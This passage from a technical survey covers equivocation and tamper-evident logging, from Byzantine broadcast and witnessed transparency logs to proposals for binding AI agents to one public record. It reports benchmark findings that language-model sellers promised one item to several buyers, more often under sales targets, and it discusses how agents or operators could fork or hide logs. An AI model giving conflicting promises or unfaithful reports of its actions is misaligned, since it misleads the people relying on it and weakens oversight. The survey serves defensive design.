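The echo threshold is the smallest *q* that satisfies the uniqueness condition, 2*q* − *n* > *f*, which for ten machines is again seven. Suppose B accepts a message after receiving seven ready messages. At least four of them came from correct machines, which sent them to everyone. Four are enough to make every other correct machine send its own, so all seven correct machines send one, and every correct machine can accept the message. If the sender is faulty, however, it is possible that no correct machine ever accepts anything, as *Atomic Read/Write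 Memory in Signature-free Byzantine Asynchronous Message-passing Systems* (2016) notes.

This stronger guarantee takes many more messages than cosigning. *Interactive Consistency in practical, mostly-asynchronous systems* (2014) gives a count of 2*n*² + *n* messages for Bracha's protocol, or 210 for ten machines. Cosigning with ten witnesses takes 20 messages to collect the signatures, plus one for each reader.

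Large messages widen the difference, because machines running Bracha's protocol repeatedly forward the whole message. In a simulation in *From Bracha to Coded MBRB* (Wang, Kullberg and colleagues, 2026), Bracha's protocol sent about 1.7 gigabytes to broadcast 1 megabyte among 30 machines. A newer protocol that uses coded fragments sent only 128 megabytes, but it used about three times as many processor instructions. Witnesses who only sign a digest avoid most of this traffic.

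### Waiting for thousands of witnesses

Cosigning adds at least one round trip to every statement, and it stops if too few witnesses are online. With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, four simultaneous outages halt it, even if everyone is honest.

Large groups also produce many signatures to collect and check. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) addressed this with a protocol called CoSi, which arranges the witnesses in a tree. Each witness combines its signature with the signatures from the branches below it and passes the result up. The final signature typically takes less than 100 bytes, plus a list of any offline witnesses so that readers can check it against the other witnesses' keys. In a test with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds per round trip, about 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in roughly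 two seconds. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses.

Syta and colleagues let each reader choose a threshold, such as half the witnesses. With half, two conflicting statements could get signatures from entirely different witnesses. A low threshold can still guarantee exposure if *q* is greater than *f*, because each accepted statement has then been seen by at least one honest witness, which can publish it. The group of ten needs four signatures for exposure and seven for uniqueness.

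### A public log with two versions

Web browsers rely on certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for which key belongs to which website. A dishonest or hacked authority can issue a false certificate, which lets an attacker impersonate a site. Certificate Transparency therefore puts certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for any they didn't request.

But each log has a single operator, who can equivocate. The operator can show a browser a version of the log that contains a false certificate and show the site's owner a version without it. This fork is called a split view. Syta and colleagues point out that an attacker could do the same to chosen victims by stealing the keys of one certificate authority and two logs.

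Comparing log versions exposes the fork only if the victim can reach other readers, and an attacker who controls the victim's network can prevent that. In June 2026, a contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, which develops witnessed logs, gave the example of the iPhone in the San Bernardino dispute between Apple and the FBI. The phone was isolated, so it couldn't have compared logs with other devices, but it could have checked witness signatures delivered with a software update.

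*Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies how witnesses can prevent split views. For each log, a witness needs to store only the size and root digest of the latest version it has signed. The log's operator submits a new root with a Merkle proof that the new version extends the old one. The witness checks the proof, saves the new root, and then signs it. Readers accept a root only if a quorum of witnesses has signed it. Witnesses may sign the log at different sizes, but if two accepted roots share an honest witness, both belong to the same history.

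A witness can help create a fork if its record of what it has signed is out of date, just as an enclave can after a rollback. Suppose it checks two requests at once, one for 100 entries and one for 120, and saves the 100-entry version last. The operator can then get its signature on a second, different set of entries 101 to 120. To prevent this, the protocol requires the witness to check its record and save the new root as one indivisible step.

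Witnesses don't check whether the log's entries are true. Monitors, which can be people or programs, search the log for false entries, but the operator may show them an outdated root. Timestamps on the signatures help reveal the root's age, but the specification doesn't yet define how monitors should obtain the current one.

### Witness networks in 2026

Several organisations run public witnesses, but many are still for testing. In April 2026, Google's TrustFabric team listed witnesses for development and staging (a final trial stage) and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists testing and staging witnesses from an independent operator. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging witness, which is monitored but doesn't trigger phone alerts if it fails.

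The witnesses' independence is also limited. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, custodians hold 15 dedicated devices called ArmoredWitnesses, but TrustFabric operates them all. Sigsum's first production policy names three witnesses run by three companies, but the companies have the same parent company, which *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) identifies as a weakness.

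Some quorum rules are also too weak to guarantee uniqueness. Rudberg's example of a simple rule is three signatures out of five. Two such quorums may share only one witness, so the rule prevents split views only if every witness is honest. Requiring four signatures would tolerate one faulty witness.

A much larger use of cosigning is planned for the web. With Merkle Tree Certificates, each certificate authority logs its own certificates, and browsers can require signatures from other organisations before they trust the log. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing the standard, and its July 2026 draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), recommends a quorum of additional cosigners but lets browser makers choose the rule. With a larger quorum, browsers rely less on each cosigner, but certificates get bigger because each signature takes at least 2,420 bytes in the quantum-resistant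 scheme that Chrome plans to use.

Chrome plans to require the authority's own signature and one from a mirror, a witness that also publishes a full copy of the log. DeBlasio (2026) specifies in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like in Chrome* that a different organisation must run the mirror, though the details aren't final. An authority could still give two mirrors different versions of its log, and Chrome would accept certificates from both versions. Monitors that read every mirror would notice the conflict, and browsers could then reject the affected certificates. The plan therefore exposes split views but doesn't prevent them, and a dishonest mirror could help an authority hide one.

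In the discussion that Benjamin's *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* (2025) started, Ben Laurie objected that, with this design, an authority with a single log can't issue certificates while the log is down. Benjamin replied that mirrors could serve readers and that an authority could run several logs if it needed to. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) schedules the first public use of the design for early 2027. Outside the web, Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes witnessed logs for receipts of AI agents' actions.

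### Using Bitcoin as the witness

A log can also rely on a public blockchain instead of named witnesses. Bitcoin's ban on spending the same coins twice is a rule against equivocation, and *Catena* (Tomescu and Devadas, 2017) uses it to protect a log.

The log's operator starts with one Bitcoin transaction, which readers must obtain from a reliable source. Each later transaction carries one log statement and has a single spendable output, a small amount of money that the operator pays to itself. The next transaction in the log must spend that output. To put two different statements at the same position in the log, the operator would have to spend the same output twice, but the Bitcoin network accepts only one of the two transactions.

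Readers have to check this chain of payments. Otherwise the operator could publish two unrelated transactions and show one to B and the other to C. Readers don't need the full blockchain, which was almost 90 gigabytes in late 2016. At that time, a reader needed about 35 megabytes of block headers, plus around 600 bytes for each statement.

Catena can log only one statement roughly every ten minutes, and readers should wait about an hour before relying on a statement. Tomescu and Devadas estimated fees of 7 to 12 US cents per statement at the time. A statement can be the root of a Merkle tree, so one fee can cover many records.

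The guarantee fails if an attacker has enough computing power to fork Bitcoin, and it weakens if the attacker can cut a reader off from the real block headers. Headers don't show whether anyone has spent the latest output, so the operator can still hide the newest statement from a reader.

### Signatures that give away the key

Poettering and Stebila (2015), in *Double-authentication-preventing signatures*, propose a scheme that instead penalizes signers who equivocate. Each signature covers a subject, such as a website's name, and a message, such as the site's public key. If the signer signs two different messages for the same subject, anyone who has both signatures can calculate the signer's secret key.

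The secret key is the pair of prime factors of a large public number. For example, if the public number is 77, then 2 and 9 both count as square roots of 4, because 2² = 4 and 9² = 81 each leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. The difference between the roots is 7, which is a factor of 77. Anyone who learns both roots can therefore find the key, but one root alone doesn't reveal it.

In the full scheme, the subject determines a list of numbers, each with two such roots. For each number, the signer reveals one root, chosen by a bit of the message's digest. A second message for the same subject has a different digest, so the signer reveals the other root of at least one number. With 1,024-bit keys, a signature is about 20 kilobytes, and the researchers' implementation took 0.3 seconds to sign and 0.1 seconds to verify.

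Poettering and Stebila designed the scheme partly to help certificate authorities resist legal pressure. If a government orders an authority to issue a second certificate for a website, the authority can argue that using that certificate against someone would let that person forge certificates for any site.

This deterrent works only if someone obtains both signatures. If B and C never compare theirs, the key stays secret and the equivocation succeeds. Even if they do, the proof may come too late. The threat also does little to deter a thief using someone else's key, or a signer who can easily get a new one. A dishonest signer can avoid exposing the key by using slightly different subjects, unless readers know exactly which subject to expect.

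The basic scheme also assumes that the signer created the key correctly. A signer who planned to cheat from the start might create a key that doesn't leak when they sign two messages for the same subject, so readers would need a zero-knowledge proof that the key is well formed. If an honest signer's server loses the record of what it has signed, the signer may accidentally sign a second message for the same subject and give away its key.

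## Which AI agent systems already use these mechanisms?

Operators can use tracing tools to record what an AI agent does, but they can usually edit those records. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) checked the documentation of eleven such tools and found none that makes changes to stored records detectable. Since mid-2025, researchers and engineers have proposed at least a dozen alternatives built on signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees.

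*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines the goal as agent non-repudiation, which means nobody can later deny that an action happened, change its recorded inputs and outputs, or move it to another position. Most proposals focus on operators who rewrite a log afterward, but an operator who keeps two logs at once is harder to stop. Doing so can require slots that each hold only one message, proof that a receiver can pass on to others, evidence that a statement is current, and a way for readers to compare what they have seen.

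### Signed entries without slots

*From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes TrustTrack for agents from different organisations. TrustTrack relies mainly on signatures. Before an agent joins a project, it signs a policy stating the limits on what it may do and publishes the policy's digest on a blockchain. It then signs a log entry for each action. Each entry includes the policy's digest, the time and, optionally, references to other agents involved.

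Suppose agent A's policy is to sell an item to the highest bidder. A tells B in one signed entry that B has won, and tells C in another that C has won. Both entries cite the same policy and have valid signatures. The entry format has no slot number and no link to the previous entry, so A can claim that the entries concern two different sales.

Li doesn't define an adversary and reports no code or measurements, describing TrustTrack as a vision proposal and blueprint.

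### A numbered log on the user's own computer

Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete record of what agents do on their computers, and built PunkGo to keep one. An agent submits each action to PunkGo's trusted core, the kernel, which checks the agent's permissions and budget, gives the action the next number and adds it to a Merkle tree.

Zhang compares the kernel's role to that of A2M. The comparison holds for a misbehaving agent, which can reach the log only through the kernel, but not for a cheating operator. PunkGo's kernel is an ordinary program, so anyone with administrator rights can stop it, edit its database and rebuild the tree. Zhang excludes such attackers and leaves moving the kernel into a TEE for future work. This is reasonable on a home computer, where the log protects the operator, but it becomes a problem when the operator wants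 to use the log to prove something to someone else.

Zhang notes that readers can detect a fork only by comparing their roots, and a single user has nobody to compare with. The kernel can export signed roots, but PunkGo doesn't yet publish them.

On a desktop PC, recording an action took about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the kernel handled roughly 400 actions per second. The proof for one entry among 10,000 was only 448 bytes but took 19 milliseconds to generate, because the software loads the whole tree each time. Zhang also changed an entry directly in the database and confirmed that its proof no longer matched the earlier root. None of the tests involved giving two readers different logs.

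### Publishing the log's digest

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested forks, in which different readers see different histories. The paper assumes an attacker who takes over the computer that runs the agent and can then fork the log or edit, delete or reorder its entries.

The recorder links events in a hash chain and groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree. It combines the tree's root with the previous batch's digest and publishes the resulting digest on a blockchain under the batch's number. If it publishes two digests for the same number, readers accept the earlier one and treat the later one as evidence of misbehaviour. As with A2M's logs, readers must know beforehand which blockchain account belongs to the recorder.

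The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and measured how often each version of the system noticed:

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last event because no later event depended on it. It also did not detect any forks, since no hash chain can until readers compare the branches. The 100% in the last column applies only to batches whose digests are already public. At one event per second, an operator has up to 100 seconds to show different readers conflicting versions of the latest events, or longer if it delays publication.

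The full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record each event. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated from tests on a trial network that publishing digests for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Batches of ten events would shorten the gap to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's own system, instead seals the record of a complete agent run with a signature and a trusted timestamp, and enters it in a Merkle log. In tests, it detected all three kinds of tampering. But whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record, and no later check will reveal that the record is false.

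### The equivocation window

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) examines what can happen before a record becomes public. It considers workflows whose stages run on computers with different owners, including some on satellites. A stage might call a language model, search documents or use a tool.

The computer that runs a stage is its recorder. It creates a commitment containing digests of the stage's input, output and context (such as the model version) and of the rules for checking the result, then publishes it on a blockchain. Alimoğlu assumes that the recorder may lie, withhold commitments or reuse old ones, but can't forge other parties' signatures or change the blockchain.

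A recorder that loses its connection stores its commitments and publishes them later. Until then, it can commit to two different outputs for the same stage without either being public. Alimoğlu calls this period the equivocation window.

Increasing sequence numbers don't stop a recorder from signing conflicting statements. Suppose stage 3 of a workflow chooses a supplier. While offline, recorder A signs "supplier 1" with number 7 and "supplier 2" with number 8, then publishes both after reconnecting. A blockchain contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) that checks only whether the numbers increase will accept both. The check stops A from reusing number 7, but it doesn't tie either number to stage 3. Levin and colleagues' first BitTorrent design had a similar flaw.

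Alimoğlu therefore gives each execution an identifier:

*eid*ᵢ = H(*w* ‖ *i* ‖ H(*x*ᵢ))

Here *w* identifies the workflow run, *i* is the stage's position and *x*ᵢ is its input. The contract accepts only one commitment per recorder for each identifier. The output isn't part of the identifier, so "supplier 1" and "supplier 2" have the same identifier, and the contract rejects whichever commitment arrives second.

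The contract accepts a commitment only if it also names the recorder's latest published commitment, so each recorder has a single public chain.

Alimoğlu tried four cases on a contract running on an Ethereum test network, with a five-second pause in place of a real disconnection:

| What the recorder did | Result |
|---|---|
| Made three commitments offline and published them in order | Accepted |
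| Published a conflicting claim about the same execution with a higher sequence number | Rejected |
| Published commitments out of order | Rejected |
| Signed two successors to the same commitment and published one | Accepted, with no sign of a fork |

In the last case, A can still equivocate before it publishes. While offline, A can give B a signed commitment to "supplier 1", then publish "supplier 2" after reconnecting. B can prove that A forked its chain by comparing its copy with the blockchain, but B may already have placed an order. To be safe, B would have to wait for publication. A can also run the stage several times and publish only the result it prefers, because unpublished commitments leave no record.

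Because the identifier is computed by A without supervision, A can describe one execution as part of two different workflow runs, obtain two identifiers and publish a different output under each. Two recorders can also publish conflicting results for the same stage. A signature from the party that assigns the work could prevent both problems, but the protocol doesn't include one. The contract also rejects an honest recorder's second attempt with the same input, because it has the same identifier as the first.

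Alimoğlu suggests having witnesses countersign each recorder's latest commitment and share these commitments with one another. One honest witness that the recorder can reach would be enough to expose a hidden branch. That witness would have to be reachable during the outage to help B before the connection returns.

Publishing a commitment took 11 to 18 seconds, even for a stage that ran in a fifth of a second, but a recorder can keep working while it waits. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed for the cheaper network, 100,000 separate commitments would cost about $540. Batching would reduce the cost, but the contract would then receive only a digest of each batch, so it couldn't reject duplicate identifiers inside it.

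### Checking an answer that changes every time

An agent that commits to only one answer may still give a false one. PeerReview's witnesses check a node by replaying its program, which doesn't work for a language model that can answer the same question differently each time.

In Alimoğlu's protocol, anyone can challenge a commitment by rerunning the stage several times. The challenger then measures the distance in meaning between the committed answer and each new one, using a small language model that turns texts into lists of numbers. The committed answer passes if the median distance is at most 0.608. Alimoğlu also tested a threshold that adapts to each question, equal to the average distance between the new answers plus one standard deviation.

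These are the results with five new answers per challenge:

| Committed answer | Rejected with the fixed threshold | Rejected with the adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Confident false answer to the right question | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False answer designed to pass the adaptive threshold | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

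One false answer reversed the order of two Civil War battles and swapped their dates, yet its distance was only 0.115 because it was still about the same battles. Running the stage more often doesn't help the fixed threshold, since the extra runs only measure the same small distance more precisely. The adaptive threshold works better but needs enough new answers. With three new answers instead of five, it rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers.

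### Tasks that pass from agent to agent

In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each do part of a task and hand the rest to another agent, which may have a different operator. In their protocol, every message includes the task's identifier, a step number and a digest of the previous message. The sender signs the message, and the full record travels with the task.

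The task and step number together act as a slot. An honest agent accepts each step of a task only once, so it never signs two different messages for the same step. If an auditor finds two such messages with valid signatures from one agent, that agent is malicious. But as with Poettering and Stebila's signatures, an honest agent that loses its record in a crash could sign twice and incriminate itself.

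If an agent sends different versions of a task to two others and both are completed, the user receives two results and can forward them to the auditor. If one version disappears before completion, the auditor asks every agent allowed to work on the task for its records. This exposes any conflicting version that reached an honest agent, but only afterward. Laws and colleagues assume that the auditor is trustworthy and that malicious agents don't collude.

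They tested 13 attacks on teams of four agents, and on average their system included the culprit among its suspects 98% of the time. None of these attacks involved equivocation, so the tests didn't cover the proof about conflicting messages. The auditor's language-model component also assumed an attack had taken place, so the tests don't show how often it would accuse an honest agent.

Passing the full record from one business to another can be a problem. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of agents that negotiate for different firms, examines a case where confidentiality limits what a shared record can contain.

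### Receipts from the other side

Sello, the protocol in Figuera's *Notarized Agents*, is designed to work even if an adversary controls both the agent and its operator. The services that the agent contacts sign the records, so the agent's owner, the person it acts for, can check what it did without relying on the agent or its operator to be honest.

The agent presents an authorisation token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The issuer signs the token, so the operator cannot substitute another key. After handling a request, the service encrypts a receipt with the owner's key, signs it and submits it to a public log with witnesses. The owner finds the receipts by searching for the token's digest. If the agent reports payment 1 but the bank received payment 2, the owner can see the difference from the bank's receipt.

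Sello doesn't number an agent's actions across services. An agent that promises the same item to two shops therefore leaves two genuine receipts, and only the owner can read both. The owner may miss some receipts, because they can use the log to verify that a receipt is included but not that a search returned every match. Actions that involve no participating service leave no receipt.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times exclude network delay.

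Figuera compared Sello with seven other receipt projects and concluded that the receiving service doesn't sign receipts in any of the seven. This conclusion seems too strict for Signet. By Figuera's description, Signet lets the server that gives an agent access to a tool sign receipts with its own key, although Signet doesn't publish them in a public log.

### Which ingredients each system has

| System | Unique slots | Transferable proof | Freshness | Comparing views |
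|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustTrack | None | Agent's signature | Agent's own timestamps | Optional blockchain record |
| PunkGo | Entry number, if the kernel is honest | Merkle proof and signed root | None | Readers must compare roots themselves |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Batch number | Merkle proof and published digest | Up to the last published batch | Blockchain |
| Alimoğlu's protocol | Execution identifier for each recorder | Published commitment | None while the recorder is offline | Blockchain, after publication |
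| Laws and colleagues' protocol | Task and step number | Agents' signatures | Timestamps and deadlines | Auditor collects records |
| Sello | None across services | Service's signature, but only the owner can read the receipt | Time assigned by the log | Witnessed log |

The six designs are weakest on freshness. Unlike A2M and TrInc, none of them lets a reader send a nonce and receive a signed statement of the latest entry. An operator can therefore hide recent actions from a reader, at least for a while, even if the older record is sound.

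### Prototypes and draft standards

Six of these systems have running code: PunkGo, Agent Flight Recorder, NovaFabric, Sello, and the protocols of Alimoğlu and of Laws and colleagues. All six are research prototypes or early software, and at least five have public code. TrustTrack and the system in the study of negotiating agents are designs. Figuera wrote in 2026 that no services had adopted Sello because they had no incentive to issue receipts.

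Engineers have also submitted at least five relevant drafts to the IETF. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) builds on an IETF framework for logging signed statements. The operator signs each record, and an independent custodian runs the log. The registration rules cover the hash chain, timestamp order and gaps in the numbering. Someone other than the operator therefore enforces the slots, but readers still depend on the custodian to show them all the same log.

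In Hood (2026), *AGTP-LOG*, the platform that runs the log signs the records, so an agent can't forge its own history. The platform could still equivocate, and the IETF draft leaves the role of witnesses to a later version. A third draft on the IETF's website, for an Agent Audit Trail, requires a hash chain but makes signatures optional. Without signatures, two conflicting chains don't prove who wrote them.

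*Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines public logs with attestations about the system that produced each record. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines a signed format for an agent's conversations and tool use.

Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit. The versions by Emirdag, by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, and by Hood were set to expire between 15 October and 27 November 2026. The law doesn't yet push operators toward these designs either. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, it doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering.

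## What would bind an AI agent to one public story?

A numbered log of an AI agent's actions doesn't determine which of the agent's statements have to match, or who is responsible if they don't. Suppose a company uses an agent to rent out its computers. The agent promises buyer A exclusive use of machine 3 from 14:00 to 15:00 on Friday, then promises buyer B the same machine for the same hour. Neither conversation looks suspicious on its own, so the buyers may not discover the conflict until Friday.

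Sending different messages is equivocation only where the rules require the same message, so the agent may greet the two buyers differently and quote them different prices. But an exclusive hour can have only one holder, so the agent should give the same answer to everyone who asks who holds it. Clement and colleagues defined equivocation for replicas, so applying their definition to conversations is an inference. A replication protocol also specifies its messages in advance, but for an agent, someone first has to write down which statements must be the same for everyone.

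### Agents that promise one item twice

Agents already make this mistake. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents each. Five language models took turns controlling the same 20 agents for seven simulated days. Accepting an offer didn't reserve the item, because people on real marketplaces often arrange sales by message and have to track them themselves.

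Across three markets, all five models tried to promise one item to several buyers, in a total of 71 cases. In one case, a seller run by GPT-5.5 promised its only tablet to two people. Nobody had told these agents to cheat, and their instructions required them to list only items they owned. When Wang and colleagues added sales targets and deadlines, the number of cases rose to 107. The number of deals also grew by about a third, which may explain part of the increase.

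An honest operator can prevent such accidents without trusted hardware. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) puts a gate between the agent and the database. The gate records what the agent reads while deciding, locks the data concerned and, in its strict mode, carries out the action only if everything the agent read still holds. If the agent read that the hour was free but someone has since taken it, the gate blocks the promise. The prototype prevented every error that He and Yu introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per action.

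But the operator runs both the gate and the database, so a dishonest operator can bypass them. Buyers who don't trust the operator need evidence the operator can't alter.

### Why answers vary

An agent can't simply give everyone identical answers, because language models' answers vary even when nothing relevant has changed. The models normally choose each token (a word or part of one) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Yet *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that repeating a request at temperature zero produced distinct answers in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with llama3.1-8b, both older models. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different.

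According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main reason a model can answer the same request differently at temperature zero is that the server's workload varies. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which may change the token the model picks and everything after it. When Thinking Machines sent one request to a large model 1,000 times, it got 80 different answers, all with the same first 102 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips also matter, and that reasoning models are especially sensitive to early rounding differences.

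A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models four questions about quitting smoking, each time posing as one of 12 invented people. Every model named prescription drugs less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Five of the six models gave fewer facts to people who claimed expertise than to novices. The invented people also differed in other ways, such as how long they had smoked, so the study doesn't isolate the effects of age and expertise.

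*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that a stated identity changed Llama 3.3's answers, although the model's stored knowledge stayed stable. Earlier conversation can also change a model's answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 90% of questions about its own identity correctly when they came first, but only 63% after a conversation about chakras.

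The listener doesn't always matter this much. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open-weight models. The user's stated identity changed their pronouns and the length of their answers but didn't weaken safety warnings. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a decision system called Jev chose the same level of remedy for all 36 versions of a complaint in only 63% to 74% of cases. But consistent differences between the invented complainants explained less than 2% of the variation within a complaint, and the complaint's wording mattered far more.

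An honest agent may therefore express one promise in dozens of ways, each with its own digest. Readers who compared digests of the raw text would wrongly accuse it of equivocating. Exactly repeatable computation wouldn't prevent this, because buyers A and B send the agent different messages. Comparing meanings is too lenient, as Alimoğlu's test with the reversed battles showed.

A better approach is to separate the agent's commitments from its conversation. The agent can word its messages freely, but it puts each promise in a short record with fixed fields for the machine, the hour and the buyer, and only this record needs a slot.

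### Which statements have to match

The table applies the definition to five kinds of statement. The classification is an inference, since none of the work on trusted counters deals with language models.

| Statement | What the slot stands for | What must be the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive promise | The item | Who gets it |
| Public offer | The offer's number | Its terms |
| Declared policy | The policy's name and version | Its text |
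| Report of a past action | The action's log entry | What happened |
| Advice or explanation | None | Only what a declared policy guarantees |

Private quotes can differ from buyer to buyer unless the operator has declared a single price. Auction rules can be stricter and require one reserve price for all bidders. Levin and colleagues say TrInc could prevent an auctioneer from equivocating about that price.

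For advice, the rule should apply to the policy and not to each answer. In the smoking study, for example, some of the differences that Yousefi and colleagues measured may be appropriate, because US guidelines don't recommend prescription drugs for teenagers who want to quit. An operator could declare which core facts each age group will receive. Everyone would then see the same policy, even if their advice differed.

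Yousefi and colleagues tested a simpler version by instructing models to give every user the same core facts while adapting the tone. The instruction narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 percentage points, but its effect on the total number of facts varied between models. An instruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent follows its declared policy, and a counter can prove only that everyone saw the same policy.

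An agent's reports of its past actions shouldn't rely on the model's memory. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, the agent's tool calls go through a signing service that the agent can't control. The service logs each call and attaches the relevant entries to the agent's claims. If the agent reports that it has refunded a customer, the recipient can check the entry for the refund. This works only for results the service has observed, because a result reported by the agent's own software is still an unverified claim. An agent may have to withhold details from some people, but what it does tell them must match the entry.

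### Slots 42 and 43

Suppose the operator's machine has a TrInc counter, and the agent has to attest to every promise. The two promises then look like this:

| Slot | Counter movement | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | From 41 to 42 | Machine 3, Friday 14:00, buyer A |
| 43 | From 42 to 43 | Machine 3, Friday 14:00, buyer B |

Both attestations are valid, but the agent has sold the same hour twice. Similarly, the BitTorrent peer in Levin and colleagues' example could hide a piece without reusing a counter value.

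The operator can prevent the double sale by tying the slot to the item. It publishes a catalogue that gives each hour its own counter, and it sells an hour by moving that counter from 0 to 1. Once A has the attestation "from 0 to 1", the agent can't produce a second one for that hour. It could give B an attestation that reads "from 1 to 1" or "from 1 to 2", but B would reject either because only the move from 0 to 1 counts as a sale.

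This takes more memory than numbering the promises. If the operator wants to sell the hours in any order, the trusted component has to distinguish every possible set of sold hours. A week has 168 hours, which gives 2¹⁶⁸ possible sets, so a component that keeps its own record needs at least 168 bits. A single counter for 168 promises needs 8 bits. The 168-bit minimum follows from the pigeonhole argument that Levin and colleagues used for counters, although they didn't apply it to a catalogue.

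The catalogue has to be the same for everyone. Otherwise, the operator could assign the hour to one counter in A's copy and another in B's, and sell it twice, once on each counter. Witnesses who cosign the catalogue can prevent this. The entries also mustn't overlap. If the catalogue listed both 14:00 to 15:00 and 14:30 to 15:30, the agent could sell the half hour from 14:30 to 15:00 twice without reusing a slot.

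If the promises share one counter, B can still find the conflict by reading the log:

1. B receives the promise in slot 43 and sends a new nonce.
2. The trusted component returns a status attestation with the nonce, which shows that the counter stands at 43.
3. B demands the records and attestations for slots 1 to 43 and checks that they leave no gap.
4. B finds the promise to A in slot 42 and refuses to pay.

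If the agent withholds slot 42, B sees the gap and also refuses. B has to read the log at least as far as the entry for its own promise. If B read it while the counter stood at 41, the hour would look free, and the agent could then fill slots 42 and 43.

The buyers also need a rule for who gets the hour, such as "the earliest promise wins." A can then rely on slot 42 after reading all the earlier slots, whatever the agent promises later. If sellers and buyers can cancel promises, the nonce also lets B tell whether the log includes the latest cancellations.

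Reading the log takes more work than checking one attestation, and it shows B what other customers have bought. The operator could hide their identities by recording digests instead. But B must still be able to recognise the hour, so the records need the same fixed descriptions as a catalogue.

The A2M and TrInc papers show what the attestations prove, including that the log is current and has no gaps. The catalogue of hours and the rule about the earliest promise are inferences from those results.

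### One agent, several histories

A counter binds whoever has to use it, but an AI agent isn't a single machine with a single history. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon that can rewind and copy agents. An L3M agent consists of a name and a set of records in Git, which stores successive versions of files. One record, the Log, is an append-only list of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. L3M computes the language model's input from the Log.

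To rewind an agent, L3M adds an entry to the Log that marks the entries after the rewind point as withdrawn, and it restores the files the agent had changed. The withdrawn entries stay in the Log but no longer appear in the model's input. Suppose the agent promises the hour to A in entry 120, and someone rewinds it to entry 100. A has already received the promise, and a rewind can't take back anything that has left the computer. But the model's input no longer includes the promise, so the model may offer the same hour to B without intending to deceive.

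A separate trusted counter would prevent the second sale if its slot were tied to the hour. Rewinding the agent wouldn't move the counter back, though a hardware rollback could. An append-only Log isn't enough alone, because the model doesn't see all of it and the buyers may not see any of it. L3M also trusts its operator, so it is designed to protect against a misbehaving agent but not a cheating operator.

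L3M can also start a new agent from any point in another agent's Log. If someone makes a copy from entry 100, when the hour is still unsold in both Logs, the original can promise it to A and the copy can promise it to B. If each has its own counter, both promises may be in slot 42, with valid attestations from different counters. The buyers can't use the name of the agent's role to tell the two apart either, because several L3M agents can share one persona, a common set of instructions and personality traits.

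Restarting after a crash can cause the same conflict. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found that an agent restored from a checkpoint may make a different decision the second time, because the model's output is partly random. An agent that promised the hour to A just before a crash might offer it to B afterward. Changing whether the agent saves before or after it acts can't fully solve this, so the study recommends safeguards outside the agent, such as durable records of its external actions.

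### Instance, model or operator?

The designer has to decide whose promises a counter should cover. These are the main options:

| Who is bound | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| One running instance | Identifies the copy that made the promise | A new copy starts without any promises |
| The language model | Covers every agent that uses it | Unrelated businesses use the same model, and an agent can switch models |
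| The operator | Covers all copies, including restarted ones | All copies have to share the counters |

*PCM* binds the instance through a service that signs each message in the name of the run that sent it, and no agent holds a key. This lets others trace a promise to a particular run, but another run can still make a conflicting one.

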